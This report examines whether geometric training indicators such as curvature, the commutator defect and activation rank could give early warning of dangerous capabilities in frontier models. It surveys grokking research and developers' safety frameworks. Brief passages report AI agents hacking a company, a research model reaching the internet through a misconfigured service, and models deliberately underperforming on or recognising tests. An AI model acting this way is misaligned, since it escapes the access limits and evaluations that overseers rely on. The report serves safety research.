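# Whether geometric leading indicators could give early warning of dangerous capabilities in frontier training runs

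## What would a geometric early warning be?

A geometric early warning is a signal, during a neural network's training, that a new ability is about to appear. It is based on geometric indicators, which are numbers that describe the network's weights, gradients, loss surface or internal activity rather than its answers on a test. In small experiments, some of these numbers change before the network suddenly gains a new ability. If they did so reliably in the largest training runs, a developer could learn that an ability was coming before any test could detect it.

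Such alarms are of interest because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, gives this as one reason the risks of AI are hard to manage. An unexpected ability matters little if it is harmless, but much more if it lets a model carry out serious cyberattacks.

### Training and the loss surface

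A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, which set how strongly its units act on one another. A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). At each training step the model makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a single number, the loss, measures how bad those predictions were. The training software then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins. In its plainest form the rule is

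new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Each batch is only a sample of the data, so the gradient is always somewhat noisy.

Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training follows and often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, such as computer programs that pass their tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used, so an alarm that worked only in pretraining would not cover those gains. Throughout both phases, developers save checkpoints, which are copies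 of the model's weights at one moment of training, and most geometric indicators are measured on those copies.

The geometry enters with a picture. Suppose a network had only two weights. Every pair of values would be a point on a map, and the loss at that point would be its height, so that training would be a walk downhill. Real networks have billions of weights and nobody can draw their surfaces, but slope and curvature keep their meaning. The slope is the gradient. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. For a small move δ away from weights θ,

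L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that holds the curvature in every direction. The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature along the steepest-walled direction, and researchers call it the sharpness. It has a practical meaning: in plain gradient descent, if η is larger than about 2 divided by the sharpness, the step overshoots the valley floor and the loss goes up.

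Geometric measures might give early warning of an ability because the weights may stay for a long time in one region of the loss surface before they escape to another where the network solves the task properly, and the surface around them may change shape before the escape. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) gives an account of this kind for small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

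Curvature also changes for reasons unrelated to new abilities. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, found that sharpness closely follows the learning-rate schedule. It falls while the learning rate warms up and rises again when developers lower the rate late in training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that batch size also affects the landscape. In their language models of 93 and 170 million parameters, smaller batches later in training led to wider, flatter basins, and larger batches led to deeper ones. A monitor that raised an alarm at every rise in curvature would therefore sometimes raise one only because the training settings had changed.

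### Weight-space measures and representation measures

Geometric indicators come in two kinds. The first kind, weight-space measures, uses the weights or the loss as a function of the weights. Examples include sharpness and the commutator defect, which captures how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order. Another is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which estimates how degenerate the loss surface is around the current weights, meaning how freely the weights can move without changing the loss.

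A representation measure describes the network's activations (the values its internal units take) rather than the loss surface. The researcher feeds the network a chosen set of inputs, records the activations and measures the shape of the resulting cloud of points. The usual example is RankMe, the effective number of dimensions that the cloud occupies. Representation measures and loss-surface measures need not move together, and neither need follow the loss. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked RankMe through the pretraining of public models with up to 12 billion parameters. The loss fell steadily, while the activations first collapsed into few dimensions, then spread out, then contracted again.

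Evidence that activations give early warning in a large model does not show that curvature would too. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reports that RankMe, which is computed from activations, changed about 49,000 steps before a 2.8-billion-parameter language model became able to do a logical deduction task. That is probably the most striking result of its kind, but it comes from one task. In the same study, the LLC was measured only in the smallest network and showed no distinct event before abilities appeared. Sharpness did change first in that network on every hard task, but it varied so much between checkpoints that Billa judged it unusable as a monitor. Xu's results for the commutator defect come from networks of roughly 1.5 million parameters or fewer.

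### Two standard examples of a transition

A transition is a short stretch of training in which an ability goes from nearly absent to clearly present. Most research on early warning uses one of two examples.

The first is grokking, a delayed jump from memorising the training examples to solving unseen ones. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97 and had to solve the rest. It answered the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. It made very little progress on the unseen equations until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to reach near-perfect accuracy on them. For most of that time, training accuracy could not be used to predict grokking,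 because a network that answers every training equation correctly might be about to grok or might never do so.

The conditions were special, though. Long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise, and with more data the two accuracy curves stayed closer together. The network also saw the same few thousand equations repeatedly. Large language models train on a mixture of many subjects and mostly see each piece of text about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) argues that the definition of grokking has to change for them.

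Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) offer one adaptation in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They pretrained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on ordinary web text and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. On five grammatical phenomena, the models reached 80% accuracy first on pairs whose key phrase had occurred word for word in the training text, and later on the others. The delay was much milder than in modular arithmetic, and they had selected datasets on which a transition was measurable within their 2,000 training steps.

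The second example is the formation of induction heads. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A occurs again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. In the simplest form, a previous-token head in one layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head in a later layer uses those marks to find what came after the earlier A.

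*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed abruptly in the models with more than one layer, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. Over the same period, these models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text (in-context learning). One-layer models, which cannot form the necessary two-head circuit, showed neither change. Removing the heads from small models also reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was correlational and came from as few as 15 points in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) has since confirmed in a small model that forming the induction head drives the drop in loss.

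Induction heads are unusually easy to detect because their formation is such a widespread change that it leaves a visible bump in the loss curve, the only one Olsson and colleagues found. Most abilities that people care about, including arithmetic, would have too small an effect to see on a curve that averages over so many tokens. Olsson and colleagues also noted that if abilities can form abruptly, dangerous behaviour could as well.

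### Lead, miss and false alarm

Suppose a model learns to break a certain kind of cipher during a training run of 100,000 steps. Its accuracy stays below 2% until step 60,000, passes 50% at step 62,000 and reaches 95% at step 65,000. The developer, who decided beforehand to date the transition to the step where accuracy passes 50%, is tracking four indicators.

| First alarm | Lead | Kind of signal |
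|---|---|---|
| Step 50,000 | 12,000 steps | Leading |
| Step 62,000 | 0 steps | Simultaneous |
| Step 66,000 | −4,000 steps | Lagging |
| None | None | Miss |

The lead is the training step of the transition minus the training step of the alarm. A miss is a transition with no alarm. An alarm that comes after the transition is no better than a miss for a developer who wanted advance notice.

Suppose that in a second run the first indicator again jumps at step 50,000, but the model never learns to break the cipher, so the jump is a false alarm. False alarms can also occur within a run that does have a transition. If the indicator had jumped only at step 8,000, someone could call that either a warning 54,000 steps ahead or noise. The developer has to decide in advance how long an alarm stays valid, because otherwise a monitor that goes off at step 1 of every run would have the longest lead.

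The date of the transition also needs care, because it depends on which score is used. In Billa's experiments, a smoother score (the probability the model gave to the right answer) crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy crossed 50%. At that earlier point, the model typically got between 0 and 15% of answers right. An alarm between the two dates would be early if accuracy defines the transition, but late if the smoother score does.

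A signal can also track a transition very well without giving useful warning. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting point and recorded when each acquired induction heads. The time at which the previous-token head formed predicted the order in which the runs did so, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of 975 steps. A well-chosen threshold on the training loss gave the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps. Howe calls this a nowcast, meaning that it detects the transition as it happens.

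*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) gives a clear example of a lagging indicator, though from outside training. It tested alarms for language models that get stuck in repetitive loops while writing. On one model, Mistral, the alarms caught 99% of the failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had begun.

### What a warning would have to contain

With a useful warning, a developer in the middle of a training run would know whether a new ability is coming, when it will appear, which ability it is, and whether it is dangerous. A geometric indicator can indicate only whether one is coming.

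Only timing has a partial exception. Howe forecast when induction heads would form, using intervals 300 steps wide that contained the step at which they formed in all 15 held-out runs. But the forecast relied on a known precursor of one known ability, and on earlier runs that showed the usual gap between the two. Halving the learning rate more than doubled that gap. No comparable precursor is known for most of the abilities that worry developers. Billa's RankMe results are closer to what a general monitor would provide. RankMe separated hard tasks from easy ones but did not predict which of the hard tasks the model would learn first.

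Identifying the ability is harder still. When RankMe changes on a set of multiplication problems, the change is linked to multiplication because the researcher chose those problems. Billa says explicitly that such measures can detect that a reorganisation is under way without showing what kind of circuit is forming. A weight-space measure on the full training mixture lacks even that label, so a jump in it could precede better grammar in Portuguese or better exploitation of software flaws.

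Whether a capability is dangerous depends on what people could do with it and what protections are in place, so danger is not a geometric property. For example, skill at finding software flaws is useful for both repairing and attacking software. To judge the danger, a developer needs a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something that could enable severe harm. Such a test can only detect an ability that the model already has, at least partly.

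## What could a developer do with a reliable warning?

A developer could respond to an alarm from a geometric monitor in at least seven ways, from saving an extra copy of the weights to discarding part of the run. Most of the expensive responses are useful only if the developer knows something about the ability beyond the fact that it is coming.

### Seven responses

| Response | What the developer needs to know | Rough time |
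|---|---|---|
| Save checkpoints more often | Something may be about to change | Minutes per copy |
| Run automated tests | Which broad subjects to cover | Up to a few days |
| Run full dangerous-capability evaluations | Which kinds of harm to test for | Days to weeks |
| Tighten security on the weights | The model may soon be worth stealing, or hard to contain | Weeks, if not prepared in advance |
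| Change the data or the objective | Which ability is forming, and what in training feeds it | Days or more, depending on the data |
| Pause the run | How likely the danger is, and what would allow training to resume | Seconds to stop, then days or weeks |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | When the ability began to form, and how to avoid learning it again | All the training time since that checkpoint |

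Even a weak warning would be enough reason to save extra checkpoints. A copy of a trillion weights at two bytes each takes two terabytes. A copy that can be used to resume training is several times larger, because it also includes the running averages that the training software uses to calculate each step. Saving checkpoints doesn't by itself prevent a dangerous capability from developing, but it lets researchers find out later when a change began and lets the developer return to an earlier version of the model.

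The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which indicates how long tests take. Developers can finish a round of mostly automated benchmarks within days. A "bottleneck assessment" takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. It checks whether the model can supply a particular skill that people would need to cause serious harm but normally lack, for example by guiding a novice through laboratory work. Threat simulations take longer. In one, novices might try to carry out the stages of a mock biological attack with and without the model's help. The Forum doubts that developers can run such a study for every model.

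Companies can also shorten these times. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and later sometimes less than a week for a new model. Testing is harder in the middle of pretraining, because a model that has had no post-training often follows instructions badly and a benchmark may reveal little about it. The developer may have to fine-tune a copy first, which uses up part of the lead time.

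Tighter security is slow to introduce unless the company has prepared it in advance. OpenAI had this problem in August 2026, after its agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI determined on August 7 that its upcoming Astra models might have reached its "Critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. It then required its strictest isolation for all work involving them. Eleven days later, a significant number of those workloads were still on hold because they had not moved to the new environments. OpenAI's wider monitoring also used about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored.

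A developer has to know which capability is forming to change the training data or objective sensibly. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's suggestions for reinforcement learning, which include using AI agents and manual review to clean the training tasks, and penalising models that exploit flaws in their test environments. These measures target a known kind of misbehaviour. A developer who saw only a jump in curvature would not know which data to remove.

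A developer can stop a run quickly, but keeping it stopped is expensive. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now has a central system that cuts off a research job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold when it announced the pause. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports a later halt of 11 days, after a research model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet on September 20. The first halt followed the July hack and preliminary evidence about Astra, and the second followed the model's own actions, so neither began with a forecast.

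These halts were meant to repair known weaknesses. A pause over an unidentified ability would have no obvious end, because the developer would not know what to repair or which test the model should pass before training resumed. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is even harder. It discards all the training since that checkpoint, and if the data and objective stay the same, the model will probably learn the same thing again.

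### When developers test now

Companies mostly schedule their tests by development stage, the calendar or the amount of computation used. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, centers on Critical Capability Levels, defined as skill levels at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to a critical level. It also sets "alert thresholds" below that level to flag models that might reach it before the next full assessment. Google does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks various checkpoints for a material change in capability when a post-training run ends.

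Google's early warning is a safety margin in test performance. If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on security and deployment safeguards. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the threshold. Google may also test more often if progress is fast enough to use up the margin.

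OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. A warning in the middle of training would therefore matter most for the Critical level. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company needed tests it could run more often because models were improving more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI has since started requiring a safety review for a model to move from research to internal use and from there to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

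Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had the rule closest to a testing schedule within training. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods), even in the middle of a run, and also every three months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a general risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

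In Europe, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has signatories define "trigger points" for lighter tests throughout a model's life. Examples include elapsed time, training compute, stages of development and changes in the tools or computation available to the model. Signatories must explain their choice of triggers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need an update, and to revise them if post-training changes what a model can do.

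Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and control over the pace of the frontier. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model, and regulators could block training they judged too risky. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on a trial basis.

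A fixed wait partly replaces an early warning, because it creates time for tests whether or not anyone predicted an ability. It does not reduce risks during the training run itself, such as a model escaping its test environment or someone stealing its weights. The value of the rules also depends on the quality of the tests. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audits and outside tests but doubts that they will be effective, since a company could probably satisfy only the letter of such a rule if it wanted to.

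### Where a geometric alarm would fit

A reliable warning would fit into a process that some developers already use. During training, they take lightweight measurements to spot a model that may be moving beyond the current frontier. The Frontier Model Forum calls these measurements "leading indicators" and gives benchmark scores and perplexity as examples. If an indicator departs sharply from the pattern of earlier models in an area relevant to risk, the developer may investigate at once and test more thoroughly. If those tests confirm the concern, it may increase security for the rest of training or restrict access before anyone in the company uses the model. Some companies have begun to build dashboards for these indicators, but in 2025 the dashboards were not yet established practice.

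A geometric alarm could serve at the same point as a reason to run the next test early. Google's alert thresholds may draw on "other sources of information" besides test results, and the European trigger points are open-ended, so neither would need rewriting. But none of the triggers named in these frameworks is geometric. The nearest thing in use is probably OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, which starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. Those detectors check for current unsafe behaviour, such as an attempt at unauthorised access, and do not forecast abilities.

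Perplexity is the closest relative of a geometric alarm that a leading company has proposed for safety limits. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Its logarithm is the ordinary training loss, computed on held-out text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

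with the sum running over all N tokens. Perplexity is not a geometric indicator, because it scores the model's predictions, but like a weight-space measure it covers the whole model without a list of tasks.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later suggested that companies should have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass such a limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

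OpenAI's log-perplexity figures illustrate how much a single number can predict. On the company's main evaluation set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and striking abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. The company therefore knows roughly when to be careful but not which abilities to watch for, and even a perfect geometric alarm would leave it in much the same position.

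### Do abilities arrive in jumps?

An alarm for sudden changes is worth having only if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly enough for scheduled tests to miss them. The best-known evidence that they might is in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, but the one with 13 billion parameters scored clearly better.

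Each point on a curve like that is a different finished model, so the curve doesn't directly show how quickly the ability formed within any one training run. An alarm would have to work during that time.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) disputed even the jump between models, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Their argument is mostly arithmetic. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p to the power L. For an answer of ten tokens:

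| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement in a model's accuracy on each token can look like a jump when a score requires the whole answer to be correct. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic became smooth when answers were scored by how many tokens separated them from the correct ones. The paper also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities on a large collection of tasks appeared under two scores, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

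This argument doesn't show that every jump is an illusion. A cyberattack with ten necessary steps fails if any step fails, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for harm. But the argument weakens the case for geometric indicators, because a developer could get warning of a sharp rise in completed attacks from the score on individual steps. Some companies are trying this by giving partial credit on difficult tasks or by testing a challenge's component skills separately. In Billa's experiments, too, the smoother score moved long before accuracy did. A geometric indicator therefore has to outperform these smoother scores as well as the pass rate.

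Later work found that jumps can also come from random variation between training runs. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and the order of their data. At some sizes the copies fell into two groups: some solved the task well and others hardly at all. The share of successful copies rose gradually with model size, so average performance could improve smoothly even though each copy either had the ability or lacked it. A frontier developer trains only one copy, so a smooth forecast of the average may leave it quite uncertain about its own model.

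Broad ability has recently grown fast but fairly steadily. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for the best public models by November 2026.

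Suppose a company had decided that models become dangerous when they can complete 40-hour tasks. At METR's pace, models would go from 27-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks in about two months, without a sudden jump. A detector of sudden changes could miss this, and an ordinary trend line would give better warning. But METR's measure pools many tasks and compares different models, so it could hide jumps in individual skills, like the one that occurs when induction heads form.

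Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden change in capabilities with scale as a limitation. OpenAI saw a milder example in mathematics. It had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and after it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. OpenAI noticed the change quickly because it was already running the right test, but the test gave no advance warning.

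Scheduled tests have also missed failures that better timing would not have caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for very long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access in response and had to build new tests, because its existing ones had not captured those failures. Running the existing tests a week earlier because of a geometric alarm would probably have made no difference.

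An alarm that covered only pretraining would also miss a great deal. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own figures, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

The weights do not change after training. If a company gives a finished model better tools or lets it reason for longer before it answers, every weight-space measure stays the same, even if the model can now do something dangerous. A representation measure might change, because longer reasoning passes different text through the network, but someone would have to measure it on that text. The Frontier Model Forum warns that, months after release, better prompts or tools may bring out abilities that testers could not reach at launch. Tests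 therefore have to cover changes in prompts, tools and reasoning time.

The premise therefore holds for only some abilities. A geometric alarm would help most when an ability forms abruptly within a run, partial scores give no earlier sign of it, and the developer has a suitable test but would otherwise run it too late. The July failures don't fit this case because a suitable test was missing, and METR's trend doesn't fit because it shows no abrupt jump.

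### Geometry compared with direct testing

The main advantage of a weight-space measure is that developers don't need to list the abilities they are looking for. A test for biological weapons skills can miss an ability nobody has thought of, but a reorganisation in the weights might be visible whatever ability it produces. This would be valuable to a company like OpenAI, which expects abilities it may not be testing for. The measurement also does not depend on how well the model follows instructions, so researchers could take it on a raw checkpoint without fine-tuning.

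Geometric measurements also don't depend on the model's cooperation. A test works only if the model tries, and the Forum already recommends further testing when scores are unexpectedly low, since a model may be underperforming on purpose. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them. A model that recognises a test can answer wrongly, but it can't as easily alter the curvature of its own loss surface.

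These advantages belong mostly to weight-space measures. RankMe depends on the inputs a researcher chooses, so the researcher still needs a partial list of abilities to look for. A model might also process the inputs differently if they are recognisable as a test, though experiments on early warning have not shown this. Yet the evidence for RankMe is stronger, because it gave the most striking lead so far in a larger language model.

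The strongest argument for direct tests is that they identify the specific ability a model has gained. If a model finds and exploits a flaw in a test network, the developer knows to restrict its network access and can look at which training tasks taught it the skill. A geometric alarm doesn't identify the ability, so it could justify only general responses: extra checkpoints, a broad round of automated tests, a short pause while those tests run, and perhaps stronger general security. The developer could not use it to decide which data to remove or how far to roll back the training run.

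A failed test is also easier to act on within a company. Executives who have to delay a run can examine the attack the model carried out, and outside evaluators can repeat it. A change in the commutator defect would need a long record of correct alarms before it carried the same weight. For these reasons, a geometric indicator could not replace the tests and could at most change when and how broadly a developer runs them.

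### When is it worth acting?

How much confidence the developer needs depends on the response. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, B the benefit of responding in time if it is, and C the cost of the response. The expected gain is pB − C, so a response is worthwhile when

p > C / B

Suppose, for illustration, that responding to a true alarm has a benefit of 100 units, and that a round of extra tests uses up 1 unit and a pause uses up 30, whether or not the alarm is true. The tests are worth running if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being true, and the pause is worthwhile above 30%. If 10% of alarms are true, the expected net gain is 9 units for the tests and −20 for the pause. An indicator whose alarms are false nine times out of ten could therefore still be useful as a reason to test.

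The 1% figure makes the alarm look more useful than it is, though, because tests prevent harm only if the developer acts on them, and they make mistakes. Suppose they come back positive after 80% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, and the developer pauses only after a positive result. Out of 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are true, 80 true alarms and 90 false ones lead to a positive test. The probability of danger after a positive result is 80/170, or 47%, which is high enough to pause. But the plan now gains an average of only 1.9 units per alarm instead of 9, because the tests miss some dangerous abilities and some pauses are unnecessary. It is worthwhile only if p is above about 7%.

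An early alarm makes this worse in one respect. If the ability has not started to form, the first round of tests will find nothing, and the developer has to repeat them until the alarm expires. Ten rounds cost 10 units, so even with perfect tests the simple rule would require p above 10%. A longer lead gives the developer more time to prepare, but it can also require more rounds of testing before there is anything to find.

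The benefit also depends on what the developer would have done without the alarm. If the next scheduled test would have caught the ability soon enough to secure 90 of the 100 units, the alarm adds only the other 10. A single round of extra tests is then worthwhile only if p is above 10%, and a pause that costs 30 units is no longer worthwhile even if the alarm is certain to be true.

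## Does curvature rise before a jump in small models?

In small transformers that grok, at least one measure of curvature, the commutator defect, usually rises first. The best evidence is in two papers by Xu from early 2026. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* tracks the defect in networks learning modular arithmetic, and *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* extends the work to two other tasks. In nearly every run listed in the second paper, the defect jumped before the network could reliably solve unseen examples, in one case 112,000 steps before. But the timing of the jump doesn't reliably predict when a network will grok, and the defect also rises in networks that never do.

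### The commutator defect

To measure how much the order of two gradient steps matters, take two batches of training examples, A and B. Starting from the current weights θ, take a gradient step on A and then one on B, and call the result θ_AB. Then go back to θ, take the steps in the opposite order, and call that result θ_BA. The defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the product of the two step sizes:

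D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ × ‖η g_B‖)

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at θ, η is the learning rate used for the measurement, and the double bars stand for length.

The order matters because the first step changes the slope that the second step follows. After the step on A, the weights have moved by −η g_A, so the gradient on B has changed from g_B to approximately g_B − η H_B g_A, where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on batch B. The same reasoning applies in the other order, which gives

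θ_AB ≈ θ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A

θ_BA ≈ θ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_A g_B

The first three terms are the same in both lines, so they cancel when we subtract:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Dividing by the step sizes removes η², and to leading order the defect is

D ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ × ‖g_B‖)

If the surface has no curvature, both Hessians are zero and so is the defect.

A case with two weights, x and y, shows the arithmetic. Let the loss on batch A be 2x² and the loss on batch B be ½(x + y)², so that both are at their minimum at the origin. H_A then has a curvature of 4 along x and none along y, and H_B is a table of four ones. At the point (1, 1):

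| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| g_A | (4, 0) |
| g_B | (2, 2) |
| H_B g_A | (4, 4) |
| H_A g_B | (8, 0) |
| H_B g_A − H_A g_B | (−4, 4), of length 5.66 |
| ‖g_A‖ × ‖g_B‖ | 4 × 2.83 = 11.31 |
| Defect | 5.66 / 11.31 = 0.5 |

With real steps at a learning rate of 0.1, stepping on A and then B leads to (0.44, 0.84), while B and then A leads to (0.48, 0.80). These points are 0.057 apart and the steps have lengths 0.4 and 0.283, so the defect is again 0.5.

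The example also shows that the defect depends on the size of the gradients as well as on curvature. If the weights start at (0.1, 0.1) instead, which is closer to a minimum, both Hessians stay the same, but the gradients are ten times smaller and the defect is ten times larger, at 5. The same effect could occur in grokking, because a network that has memorised its training examples has small gradients on them. It is probably weaker there than in this example, because with the loss Xu used, curvature also tends to shrink as the network becomes confident. Still, some of the rise in the defect may come from shrinking gradients.

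The formula itself holds up well in much larger models. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) applied pairs of gradient steps in both orders to transformers of 82 million to 7 billion parameters, training only a small set of added weights. The measured difference between the two orders matched the formula with a median ratio of 1.002. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) used the same expression in language models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Given two models trained on the same two data sources in opposite orders, Sweeney could tell from the weights which order each was trained in, in 92% of cases.

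Neither work tested whether the defect rises before a new ability, and Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko give two reasons for caution. The formula matched the real steps when both used the same batches, but it failed when they computed it on one sample of data and used it to predict effects on another. The step size at which order began to matter also varied by three orders of magnitude between models and pairs of tasks. This variation suggests that a fixed alarm threshold would not carry over from one model to the next, although they did not scale the difference the way Xu did.

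Xu's training also differed from the plain gradient steps that define the defect. It used AdamW, a common optimiser that scales each step by running averages of past gradients. Sweeney notes that with such an optimiser, the effect of order is proportional to η rather than η². The defect therefore probes the loss surface at the current weights and doesn't measure how much order matters in the actual training run.

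### Where the defect rose first

Xu measured the defect at regular intervals on several random pairs of batches and took the median. The alarm goes off at the first measurement where this median exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level, which is the median of the first three measurements.

Xu first applied this rule to transformers learning six formulas modulo 97. The networks grokked four (a + b, a − b, a × b and a² + b²) and never grokked the other two (a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab). In all 12 runs that grokked at the main learning rate, 0.001, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps (1,117 on average) before accuracy on unseen equations reached 90%. Xu notes that if the order were a coin toss, the alarm would come first in all 12 runs only about once in 4,000 times. That rules out chance, but an alarm that went off early in every run, whatever the network was doing, would pass the same test.

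The other two tasks are further from arithmetic. In the Dyck task, a network trains on only 50 strings of 24 parentheses and has to give the number still open at each position. In SCAN, a network trains on 2,048 examples of translating short commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Xu varied the learning rate a hundredfold or more on both tasks, which changed how long grokking took.

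| | Modular arithmetic | Dyck | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 290,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| Runs that grokked | 4 of 6 formulas, at all six learning rates | 15 of 16 | 12 of 13 |
| Shortest and longest lead | 600 to 1,600 steps at the main learning rate; about 128,000 on average at the slowest | 200 to 65,000 steps | 800 to 112,000 steps |
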